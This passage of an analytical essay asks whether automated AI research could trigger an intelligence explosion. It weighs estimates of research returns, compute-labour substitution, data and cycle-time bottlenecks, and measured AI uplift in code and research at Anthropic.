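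So the rule is sound, but its force depends on the starting probability, which varies with the version of the claim. One per cent may be too high for hyperbolic growth that continues until machines exceed us as we exceed mice. A figure that low is harder to justify for five years of progress in six months.

People have looked to history for a starting probability. The sceptical essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* observes that the Earth still exists in its present form, so no recursive process on it has ever spiralled completely out of control. The essay grants that AI could be the first. The observation is true but proves less than it seems to, because a process can do great damage before it reaches a limit, as an atomic explosion does when it destroys a city. On the other side, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient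 Giving, finds that economic forecasts do not give good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century. That removes one argument for a very low starting probability without establishing a high one.

Thorstad writes that it would be inappropriate to place substantial confidence in the singularity hypothesis at present, and the weakness of his opponents' arguments is enough to justify this. He also makes the stronger claim that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". That is a prediction about how AI research will go, and it needs its own support from the starting probability or from the four reasons for a slowdown. A government that plans on the assumption that no explosion will come needs the same support. Chalmers divided the burden of proof in a similar way, requiring proponents to argue that no obstacle will stop the process and opponents to say which obstacle will.

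Benthall tried to meet the sceptic's share of the burden of proof by reasoning. He argued that intelligence requires prediction, and that an agent's predictions depend on only four things: the accuracy of its calculations, their speed, its prior beliefs and its data. On his account, accuracy has a maximum, and hardware limits speed. The agent cannot intelligently improve its prior beliefs, because whatever it learns counts as data, and gathering better data depends on the outside world. He concluded that the barriers to an explosion through better algorithms alone are prohibitively high.

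But Benthall shows only that limits exist, and an AI far below them could improve a lot before they mattered. His treatment of prior beliefs is also too strict here, since AI researchers regularly find model designs that learn more from the same data, and AI systems could presumably find others. His table lists the difficulty of improvement for data as "Unknown", and he admits that his argument is not decisive.

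Other sceptics rely on what has not been observed. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that no architecture has shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement, and that models' errors in training have kept falling along the expected curve, with no sudden acceleration. This argument is empirical, so new evidence can weaken it. METR's finding at Anthropic, less than a year later, does not contradict the first point, but sceptics can no longer cite a general absence of acceleration as evidence. Advocates sometimes reply that AI has not yet reached the critical threshold, but unless they say where that threshold lies, no observation could count against their claim.

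### How long one turn of the loop takes

Reasoning does establish that a self-improvement loop cannot run to infinity, and that it is possible in the sense that none of these sceptics has found a principle that forbids it. It also identifies what to measure: how much research a better model can do, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how much of the work resists speeding up. A fourth quantity, which gets less attention, is the time it takes to go once around the loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study from the research organisation Forethought, calls this the *generation time* and shows that growth cannot head for infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero. The study also describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date.

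The Chicago pile shows how much generation time matters. Its reaction took two minutes to double because a small share of its neutrons, about 0.6 per cent, came out late. Yudkowsky notes that if the pile had had the same multiplication factor without needing the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

If Chalmers's thesis is true and each generation of AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. That is about 12 years if a generation takes three months, which is within the decades Chalmers allows, and about 11 months if a generation takes a week. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how long it takes to train a model, test it and find out whether the last idea worked, and that cannot be deduced from the definition of intelligence.

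## Whether research effort brings enough progress

A self-improvement loop can run quickly and still fade if each cycle brings less progress than the last. In most fields that economists have studied, researchers find progress increasingly hard to sustain, as Thorstad's fishing pond analogy suggests. But better AI systems also supply research labour, so the outcome depends on whether they add it faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

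### Falling productivity in other fields

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the source of the standard method. It defines research productivity as the yearly percentage growth of something useful, divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. If research productivity stays constant, a team of fixed size can sustain exponential growth indefinitely, but it rarely stays constant. For example, the chip industry now needs more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips every two years.

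The estimated fall in research productivity for semiconductors depends on which research one counts. The 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues gives an 8-fold fall when it counts only the share of each firm's research that its patents link to semiconductors, and a fall of about 350-fold for Intel alone. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and 41-fold since the 1930s for the US economy as a whole. Cancer research is a partial exception, because its productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell.

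Judging by the figures for chips, a self-improvement loop need not fade even when ideas are getting harder to find. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by about 7 per cent. If denser chips had supplied researchers in proportion to their density, the research workforce would have grown about five times as fast as the industry needed to keep up its pace, and progress would have accelerated.

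The economy as a whole looks far less favourable. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calculates from the same data that US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research inputs grew by 5.15 per cent. Productivity therefore grew only about a quarter as fast as research inputs, and a self-improvement loop with that ratio would gradually slow down.

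### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues apply this economics to AI in the supplement to their paper. Leaving aside limits on compute and data, they write

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality. If this year's methods need a third of the training compute that last year's needed for the same result, A has tripled. E is effective research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of progress rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles that pace, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

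Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software quality:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

While people do the research, E depends on hiring. If a company keeps the same staff and β is 1, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles. The company has to keep adding researchers to hold the growth rate steady.

After full automation, AI systems supply all the research labour. Software that runs the same AI researcher on half the compute lets a company run twice as many on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. Putting A in the place of E, and leaving out a constant, gives

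growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and the loop accelerates. If r equals 1, the growth rate stays the same. If r is below 1, every improvement makes the next one slower, and the loop fades.

There is also a simple way to estimate r from historical data. When software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort, or the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. This ratio was about 5 for chips and about a quarter for the US economy.

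Those two figures do not apply directly to AI software. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending on both equipment and labour. A loop driven by software alone adds only labour, and Chan and colleagues point out that this lowers the relevant r.

### Seventeen months or a slow fade

For their main example, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long.

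They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double the efficiency of training. The second doubling takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine to make the sum easier:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Chan and colleagues' formula also covers r below 1, though they do not work through such a case. The last two columns of the table are additional calculations, not their results. Both columns use a β of 1.01, with λ lowered to 1.01 in the first and 0.81 in the second.

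| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 7.8 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 41 months | 75 months |
| Pace afterwards, compared with the start | 11 times | The same | 0.3 times |

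Even with r at 0.8, software still becomes 512 times as good in a little over six years, but by then it is improving at less than a third of its original pace.

In the column for r = 1.39, the total never goes much beyond 19 months, however many doublings are added, so the formula reaches infinite software quality about two months after it reaches a tenfold pace. That is impossible, so the 17-month figure comes from a point close to where the formula must break down. Chan and colleagues accept that r will eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are. Their figure holds only if r stays at 1.39 while software becomes roughly 370 times as efficient.

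The value of r also leaves out the huge amount of labour that full automation could add at once, and the example starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, if expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

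Suppose the workers in this workforce hindered one another so much that they raised the pace only tenfold. With r at 0.8, the pace would start to fall immediately. But the nine doublings that take 75 months in the table would take only 7.5 months, and they amount to more than three years of progress at today's pace. An r below 1 therefore rules out a loop that keeps accelerating, but still allows a short burst that would count as an intelligence explosion in the looser sense.

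### Where the estimates come from

The values that Chan and colleagues average come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025). Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and language models.

They measured output using existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had grown in each field. They measured input by counting the papers published in that field, using OpenAlex, a database of academic work. For language models, for example, they counted papers filed under both natural language processing and deep learning. Chan and colleagues describe this input measure as the number of different authors, which Erdil and colleagues also used when they developed the method.

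Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for software in each field, which is too little to determine λ and β. They therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. In an earlier study, Erdil and colleagues started with assumptions so loose that the 90 per cent range for r ran from 0.027 to 37.5. Adding one data point, a nine-month doubling time for the efficiency of computer vision software, narrowed the range to between 0.82 and 2.42. They warn that with so little data nobody can test whether the underlying formula is right, and that the interval has no value if the formula is wrong.

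Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The first two intervals include values below 1, so the loop could fade in those fields even if the formula is right. The interval for language models lies entirely above 1. This is the best single piece of evidence for acceleration, because most of today's leading AI systems are built on language models.

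But Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort on language models in another way, and the result is much less favourable. They looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, which means that OpenAI's combined research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of language-model software grew about threefold. In the continuous growth rates that they use,

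r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

For the field with the highest estimate, r falls to 0.96, just below the threshold of 1, when research input is measured by OpenAI's staff and compute instead of the number of papers. Ho and Whitfill suspect that counting only AI companies makes r look too low, because the companies also use ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the measured growth of the input and so raise r. This is plausible, and even a small correction would move r above 1, but nobody knows how large the correction should be.

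The best data on any kind of software come from computer chess. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and daily counts of the tests its developers ran between 2013 and 2024. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value might well be above 1. The quick method of dividing one growth rate by the other would have given 2.4, almost three times as much. The OpenAI figure comes from the same quick method, so it could be just as far off.

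A chess program is a narrow product with a small group of developers, so its r may differ from that of a language model. Erdil and colleagues obtained central values of 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These results are so far apart that the average of three fields could easily be wrong for the work AI companies do. The chess result is also a reason for caution about the higher figures, because it is the only one of these software estimates with enough data to test the formula.

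Earlier in 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns, but treated the evidence as uncertain. Their agreement with Ho and Whitfill adds less support than it might seem, because they also relied on Epoch AI's work on returns to software research. Eth and Davidson are also among Chan's co-authors, so the three papers are better read as one line of research than as independent confirmations.

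### Why 17 months is less certain than r

The growth-rate method can estimate r without separating λ from β, but the 17-month figure depends on the difference between them. That difference is very hard to measure when research effort and progress rise together. In the US data, they move so closely that 67 years of observations provide only about three years' worth of information for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of measured research effort on productivity in these data. Anyone who believes that research productivity is falling across the whole economy therefore needs other reasons to accept the formula.

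For computer vision, the 90 per cent interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02. Ho and Whitfill call estimates of λ above 1 unrealistic, because they imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They hope that the estimate of r is still about right even when the estimates of its two parts are not. However, Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 in their calculation.

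The time it takes to reach the tenfold pace depends on λ, even when β is adjusted to keep r at 1.39. With λ at 1, the value that Bloom and colleagues normally assume, it takes about 23 months instead of 17. With λ at 0.75, which they try as a check, it takes about 30 months, which would give a regulator almost twice as long to prepare as 17 months would. But software would by then have to be some 60,000 times as efficient as at the start, instead of 370 times, so limits on efficiency would be much more likely to get in the way.

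### Which way the errors run

Growth in compute probably makes estimates of r too high. AI companies expanded their compute very quickly during the years the estimates cover, and some new methods bring substantial gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more when a company trains with a lot of compute than when it trains with little. An estimate that credits researchers with the whole gain will be too high for a loop that has to run on a fixed stock of chips.

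However, most estimates cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and omit gains from later training and better software for using tools. If the same research effort also produced those gains, output grew faster than the estimates assume, and r should be higher. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software progress was steady, though they think it may have sped up with models trained to reason at length.

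Counts of papers and authors are a poor measure of research labour, and they could make the estimate of r too high or too low. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information around a layer of a network and owe a great deal to work in computer vision. A count of language papers misses that work. If vision research grew more slowly than language research, leaving it out overstates the growth of research input and makes the estimate of r too low, while faster growth in vision research has the opposite effect. Adding every vision paper would not solve the problem, because most of them probably did nothing for language models.

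More fundamentally, the derivation of r assumes that doubling software quality doubles the research workforce, but the estimates use training efficiency, for which this may not hold. The assumption is exactly true of inference efficiency, since a company can run twice as many copies of a model when each needs half the compute. Greater training efficiency lets a company train a better model with the same chips, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a better model is worth.

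Ho and Whitfill allow for this by letting research labour grow as A^c, where c is a constant. The loop then accelerates only if c times r is above 1. If r is 1.39, c must be above 0.72, which means that doubling training efficiency must make the AI workforce at least 65 per cent more productive. If it made the workforce only 50 per cent more productive, the loop would slow down even though r is above 1.

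Better models might also add far more than that. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case c could be well above 1. Ho and Whitfill similarly observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would arguably achieve little. They add that research output would plausibly have grown much more slowly if it were measured as intelligence instead of efficiency, which would lower r again. Inference efficiency avoids some of these difficulties and may have been improving faster than training efficiency, but existing estimates of r for AI research do not use it.

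The formula comes from studies of economies in which research inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but in an intelligence explosion the number of AI researchers might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The formula places no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, even though some problems have to be solved in sequence. It therefore probably overstates the speed of an explosion, and the error grows with the size of the workforce.

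### How far an argument can rely on r

Chan and colleagues write that the evidence suggests diminishing returns "would not prevent an intelligence explosion", though they mention the limited data and simplified assumptions. "Might not prevent" would be more accurate, because the estimates of r run from below 1 to well above it. An argument that needs r to be above 1 therefore cannot treat that as established. Nor can the probability that r is above 1 be read directly from the intervals, because they leave out the chance that the formula is wrong.

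The sceptical claim that the loop will fade because ideas are getting harder to find is no better supported. Moore's law had an r of about 5 even though ideas got harder to find throughout its history. The claim requires an r below 1 for AI research, and the central estimates from Ho and Whitfill's paper counts are mostly above 1, though this is weak evidence.

The 17-month figure can be used as a conditional premise if its conditions are stated with it: AI systems do all the research, λ and β stay close to their assumed values, and nothing else slows the work. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. When Ho and Whitfill make a simple correction for experimental compute that does not grow with the AI workforce, they divide every estimate of r by three, and all of them fall below 1.

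## Whether compute, data, people or time would stop the loop

Dividing r by three means assuming that extra researchers can only partly make up for a shortage of chips. They might make up for almost all of it or none of it. There is similar uncertainty about data, people for the tasks AI can't do, and time, which the loop also needs.

### Labour and chips

A haulage firm with ten lorries and ten drivers gains nothing by adding ten more drivers to the same shift, because each lorry needs one driver. Economists call such inputs complements. Grape pickers and harvesting machines are substitutes, because a vineyard without a machine can use more pickers instead.

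The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. For lorries and drivers, σ is zero because the firm keeps one driver per lorry whatever happens to wages. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

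AI research could fall on either side. With more labour, a company can choose its experiments more carefully and learn more from each, but it eventually has to test its ideas on chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies for an explosion driven by software alone. They start from the same kind of formula as the one behind r, but replace labour with "research effort", a combination of labour and experimental compute.

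If σ is above 1, the loop still accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight in research must be above 1. With a weight of one-third, this means dividing r by three. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. The loop can then explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant staff of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

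The table applies their formula to a thousandfold increase in research labour, holding compute fixed and giving it two-thirds of the weight. The figures are illustrations, not their results.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.89 | 5.7 times | About 30 times |
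| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 2.58 | About 175 times | None |

A value slightly below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but it leaves room for a large burst.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute and labour substitute easily for each other. The method assumes that companies chose the cheapest mix of labour and compute, and that AI systems did no research work before 2025.

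The data are rough. Headcounts came from a business database and did not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came partly from company accounts and partly from job advertisements and salary websites, and compute prices came from the cost of renting chips. For experimental compute, Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 per cent of its research and development compute going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio stayed constant, because the method uses only proportional changes, but it could make the result wrong if the true ratio changed over the years.

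In their first specification, Whitfill and Wu measured compute in the usual way, as the amount of calculation, and estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. In their second, they measured it as the number of experiments near the size of a company's leading model that its research compute could run, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other, such as lorries and drivers. If σ is zero, a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips would achieve no more than the original staff.

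The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while leading training runs grew much larger. A unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. But the price of an experiment at a given fraction of the leading model's size rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for such experiments instead of replacing them with staff.

The contrast held in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. With DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, the two estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated compute prices in another way, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, the threshold in their own condition for an explosion. The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be on either side of 1. They also warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong, because they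 calculated research compute as a fixed share of training compute, which means the number of large experiments never changes in their data.

So the central question is whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and better extrapolation is probably the best way around the limit. But AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, because a fixed level of skill leaves Whitfill and Wu's condition unchanged.

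A company could also find more compute. If experiments already use nine-tenths of its chips, moving the rest over from final training runs would increase the compute for experiments by only about 11 per cent. Buying chips would add more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, at which rate it would grow about fivefold during the 17 months of Chan and colleagues' example. The result would no longer be an explosion from software alone, but arguments about regulation seldom depend on that distinction. Such growth does depend on power, capital and local consent, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

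### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the best ideas may look unimpressive in small experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without individual improvements from that period. Most of these less than doubled training efficiency. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

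They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from these results to estimate that the transformer's advantage was 352-fold at the compute budgets of 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data contributed another 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

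This is direct experimental evidence that one very important gain depended on scale, but the large numbers are extrapolations from experiments on small models. The biggest had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by 2023 standards. The study reconstructs a 3,360-fold gain, which leaves part of the 22,000 unexplained, and it omits reinforcement learning and everything after 2023.

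If the finding holds more widely, a company with a fixed stock of chips would lose some of the benefit of new algorithms and might also fail to recognise the best ones. That would favour Whitfill and Wu's second specification.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a deliberately extreme model. Researchers usually treat capability as the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, C = A × T. In the extreme model,

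C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then help only while there is enough compute to exploit them.

| Algorithmic efficiency, A | Training compute, T | Capability in the usual model | Capability in the extreme model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
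| 10,000 | 200 | 2,000,000 | 40,000 |

Once A reaches 100, further discoveries add nothing until the company gets more chips. Doubling the chips then quadruples capability, because the company can use algorithms it had already discovered.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing, which made those algorithms the most useful. If chips were scarce for years, or if a company told an AI system to improve itself with fixed compute, researchers or the system might look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Economists call this directed technical change.

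Some evidence supports the reply. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They read Gundlach and colleagues' results as implying progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale, which would give only 17-fold over seven years. The two figures cover different periods and different sets of improvements, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, they suggest small training runs can improve a lot. Nobody has shown that such gains would carry over to the most capable models if compute stopped growing.

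### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. The main workaround, already common in coding and mathematics, is to have models learn from their own checked attempts.

AI research suits this method unusually well because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the new version learns faster. In biology, the same agent might have to wait for a slow, expensive or noisy experiment. A shortage of data may therefore limit what an explosion can produce more than it limits the loop. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow capability that improves algorithms from the broad capability that matters for the economy. Narrow capability could accelerate while broad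 capability hardly changes. Anyone who argues that faster AI research would lead to rapid cures or new weapons has to explain where the data for those fields would come from.

Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher who attributes most algorithmic progress to better data. They also cite a study which finds that most of this progress let models learn more from the same data, so data need not become a bottleneck. They suspect that filtering internet text gives a one-time boost, but that companies can more easily expand the supply of practice tasks for later training, perhaps by having AI systems design them. There is little direct evidence, and there are few estimates even of what AI companies spend on data.

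### Tasks that resist automation

The economist Benjamin Jones names three things that determine how far AI can speed up a field of research: the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back the whole. If a constant share of tasks needs people, that share limits the speed-up, as in Thorstad's bottleneck objection. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) reaches a stark version of this result by dividing work into small decisions, some of which are too novel for the AI and require human judgement. In this model, human effort either grows in proportion to the size of the work or stays constant, with no intermediate case.

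But the share of tasks that only people can do may shrink as AI improves. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this share falls by a fixed percentage with every 1 per cent improvement in technology. The outcome then depends on whether the share falls as fast as the AI workforce grows.

Automating one task completely can still leave a bottleneck elsewhere. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. If they cut that process's compute to almost nothing, total efficiency nearly doubles and then stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Someone measuring progress during the spurt could easily mistake it for the start of a lasting acceleration.

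The best way around these bottlenecks is to automate the remaining tasks quickly enough, including those outside software. In Davidson and colleagues' model of linked research fields, progress in software can make research on chips more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where all software research is automated but only 5 per cent of research in the other sectors is, growth heads towards infinity within six years.

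The result depends heavily on that condition. The simulation shows that a modest amount of automation elsewhere could have a large effect, but it provides no evidence on how fast companies will automate the difficult tasks. It also involves more than software, so it cannot support a claim about an explosion on existing chips. Chan and colleagues say that empirical data are lacking on which tasks will resist automation and how much they will slow progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, which is reassuring for advocates of the loop, but that finding concerns only the next year.

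### Too many researchers at once

Even if AI systems can do every research task, the company still has to divide the work among them. Copying a factory doubles its output, but copying a research team that then writes the same paper adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models, like the formula behind r, make too little allowance for this, because in these models a big enough workforce can achieve any pace of progress. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

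On this view, a field can absorb only so much research effort at any given time, and better tools for dividing and recombining work raise that limit. If the limit rises as fast as the workforce, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. So an estimate of r above 1 isn't enough to show that the loop will explode, though an estimate below 1 is still evidence against an explosion.

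New copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Anthropic's teams of cooperating agents are an early example. But groupthink remains a worry, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, but says AI teams are much less diverse today.

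Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The nearest evidence comes from a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. An agent working on NanoGPT found cheap improvements at first, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agent result comes from a single run, and METR varied the budget, not the number of agents working at the same time. It suggests that more agent effort may quickly stop producing gains, but it does not measure Trammell's ceiling.

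### The time each cycle takes

A training run can take three months or more, and adding chips can shorten it only so much, because many of its calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. An explosion that packed five years of progress into four months would have room for only one such run. Most of the progress would have to come from a single huge leap or from changes that don't require a new run. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving the same model after its initial training, or use more efficient methods to reach a given level of capability with less training. They have no direct evidence of how much progress either approach could produce.

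Cycle time also determines what shape the growth can take. In his study of generation time for Forethought, Toby Ord treats the loop as a series of separate steps. If the first cycle takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on, infinitely many cycles fit into 24 months, so capability could become infinite by then even if each cycle added only a fixed amount. If the nth cycle instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time grows without limit. Only a finite number of cycles then fit into any period, so capability stays finite throughout that period, however large the finite gain from each cycle.

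The formula behind the 17-month example leaves this out because it treats improvement as continuous. Ord thinks cycle times will almost certainly reach a minimum. An agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but these are a small part of what makes it a good researcher, so the gains would soon run out. Better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

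Growth can still be fast with a floor on cycle time. If every cycle took a month and doubled capability, capability would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Growth could even be faster than exponential if each cycle brought a larger percentage gain than the last, such as 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened the cycles, then settle into a faster but steady exponential, and finally level off.

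Whether growth goes to infinity depends on its whole future course, including how far cycle times can fall. Measurements over a limited period can be evidence for or against such growth, but Ord shows that they cannot confirm it or rule it out without strong assumptions about what happens next.

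## How much AI now helps the people who build it

No company yet runs the fully automated loop that these formulas describe. People still do the research with AI's help, so the relevant measure is *uplift*, which is how much more work they get done because they use AI. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps a team as much as doubling everyone's working speed would. Estimates for 2026 range from barely above 1 to about 4, and much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers measure uplift.

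### Counting code

Code is the easiest output to count. In a June 2026 report for Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is cautious because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more, including scripts and experimental code.

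AI can write a large share of the code without greatly raising engineers' productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as they did before coding agents. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, and one of their examples shows why. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Favaro and Clark list it as work that would not have happened without Claude. Anthropic therefore gained the value of the fixes,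 which could be much less than the value of four years of an engineer's time.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed a measure based on tasks instead of code. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. By August, Claude was leading about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but it did none of the measured work with full autonomy. The measure covers much more than coding, but it relies on Claude to judge how much Claude did, and it still measures who does the work rather than how much faster the work gets done.

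### From eight times the code to twice the research

Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that eight times as much code implies an uplift of more than 2 for Anthropic's researchers. Kwa treats research as a combination of coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. In the simplest version,

U = M^β

where U is uplift, M is the growth in code output, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that AI gives no help at all with the other half of the job, so on that point it errs on the low side.

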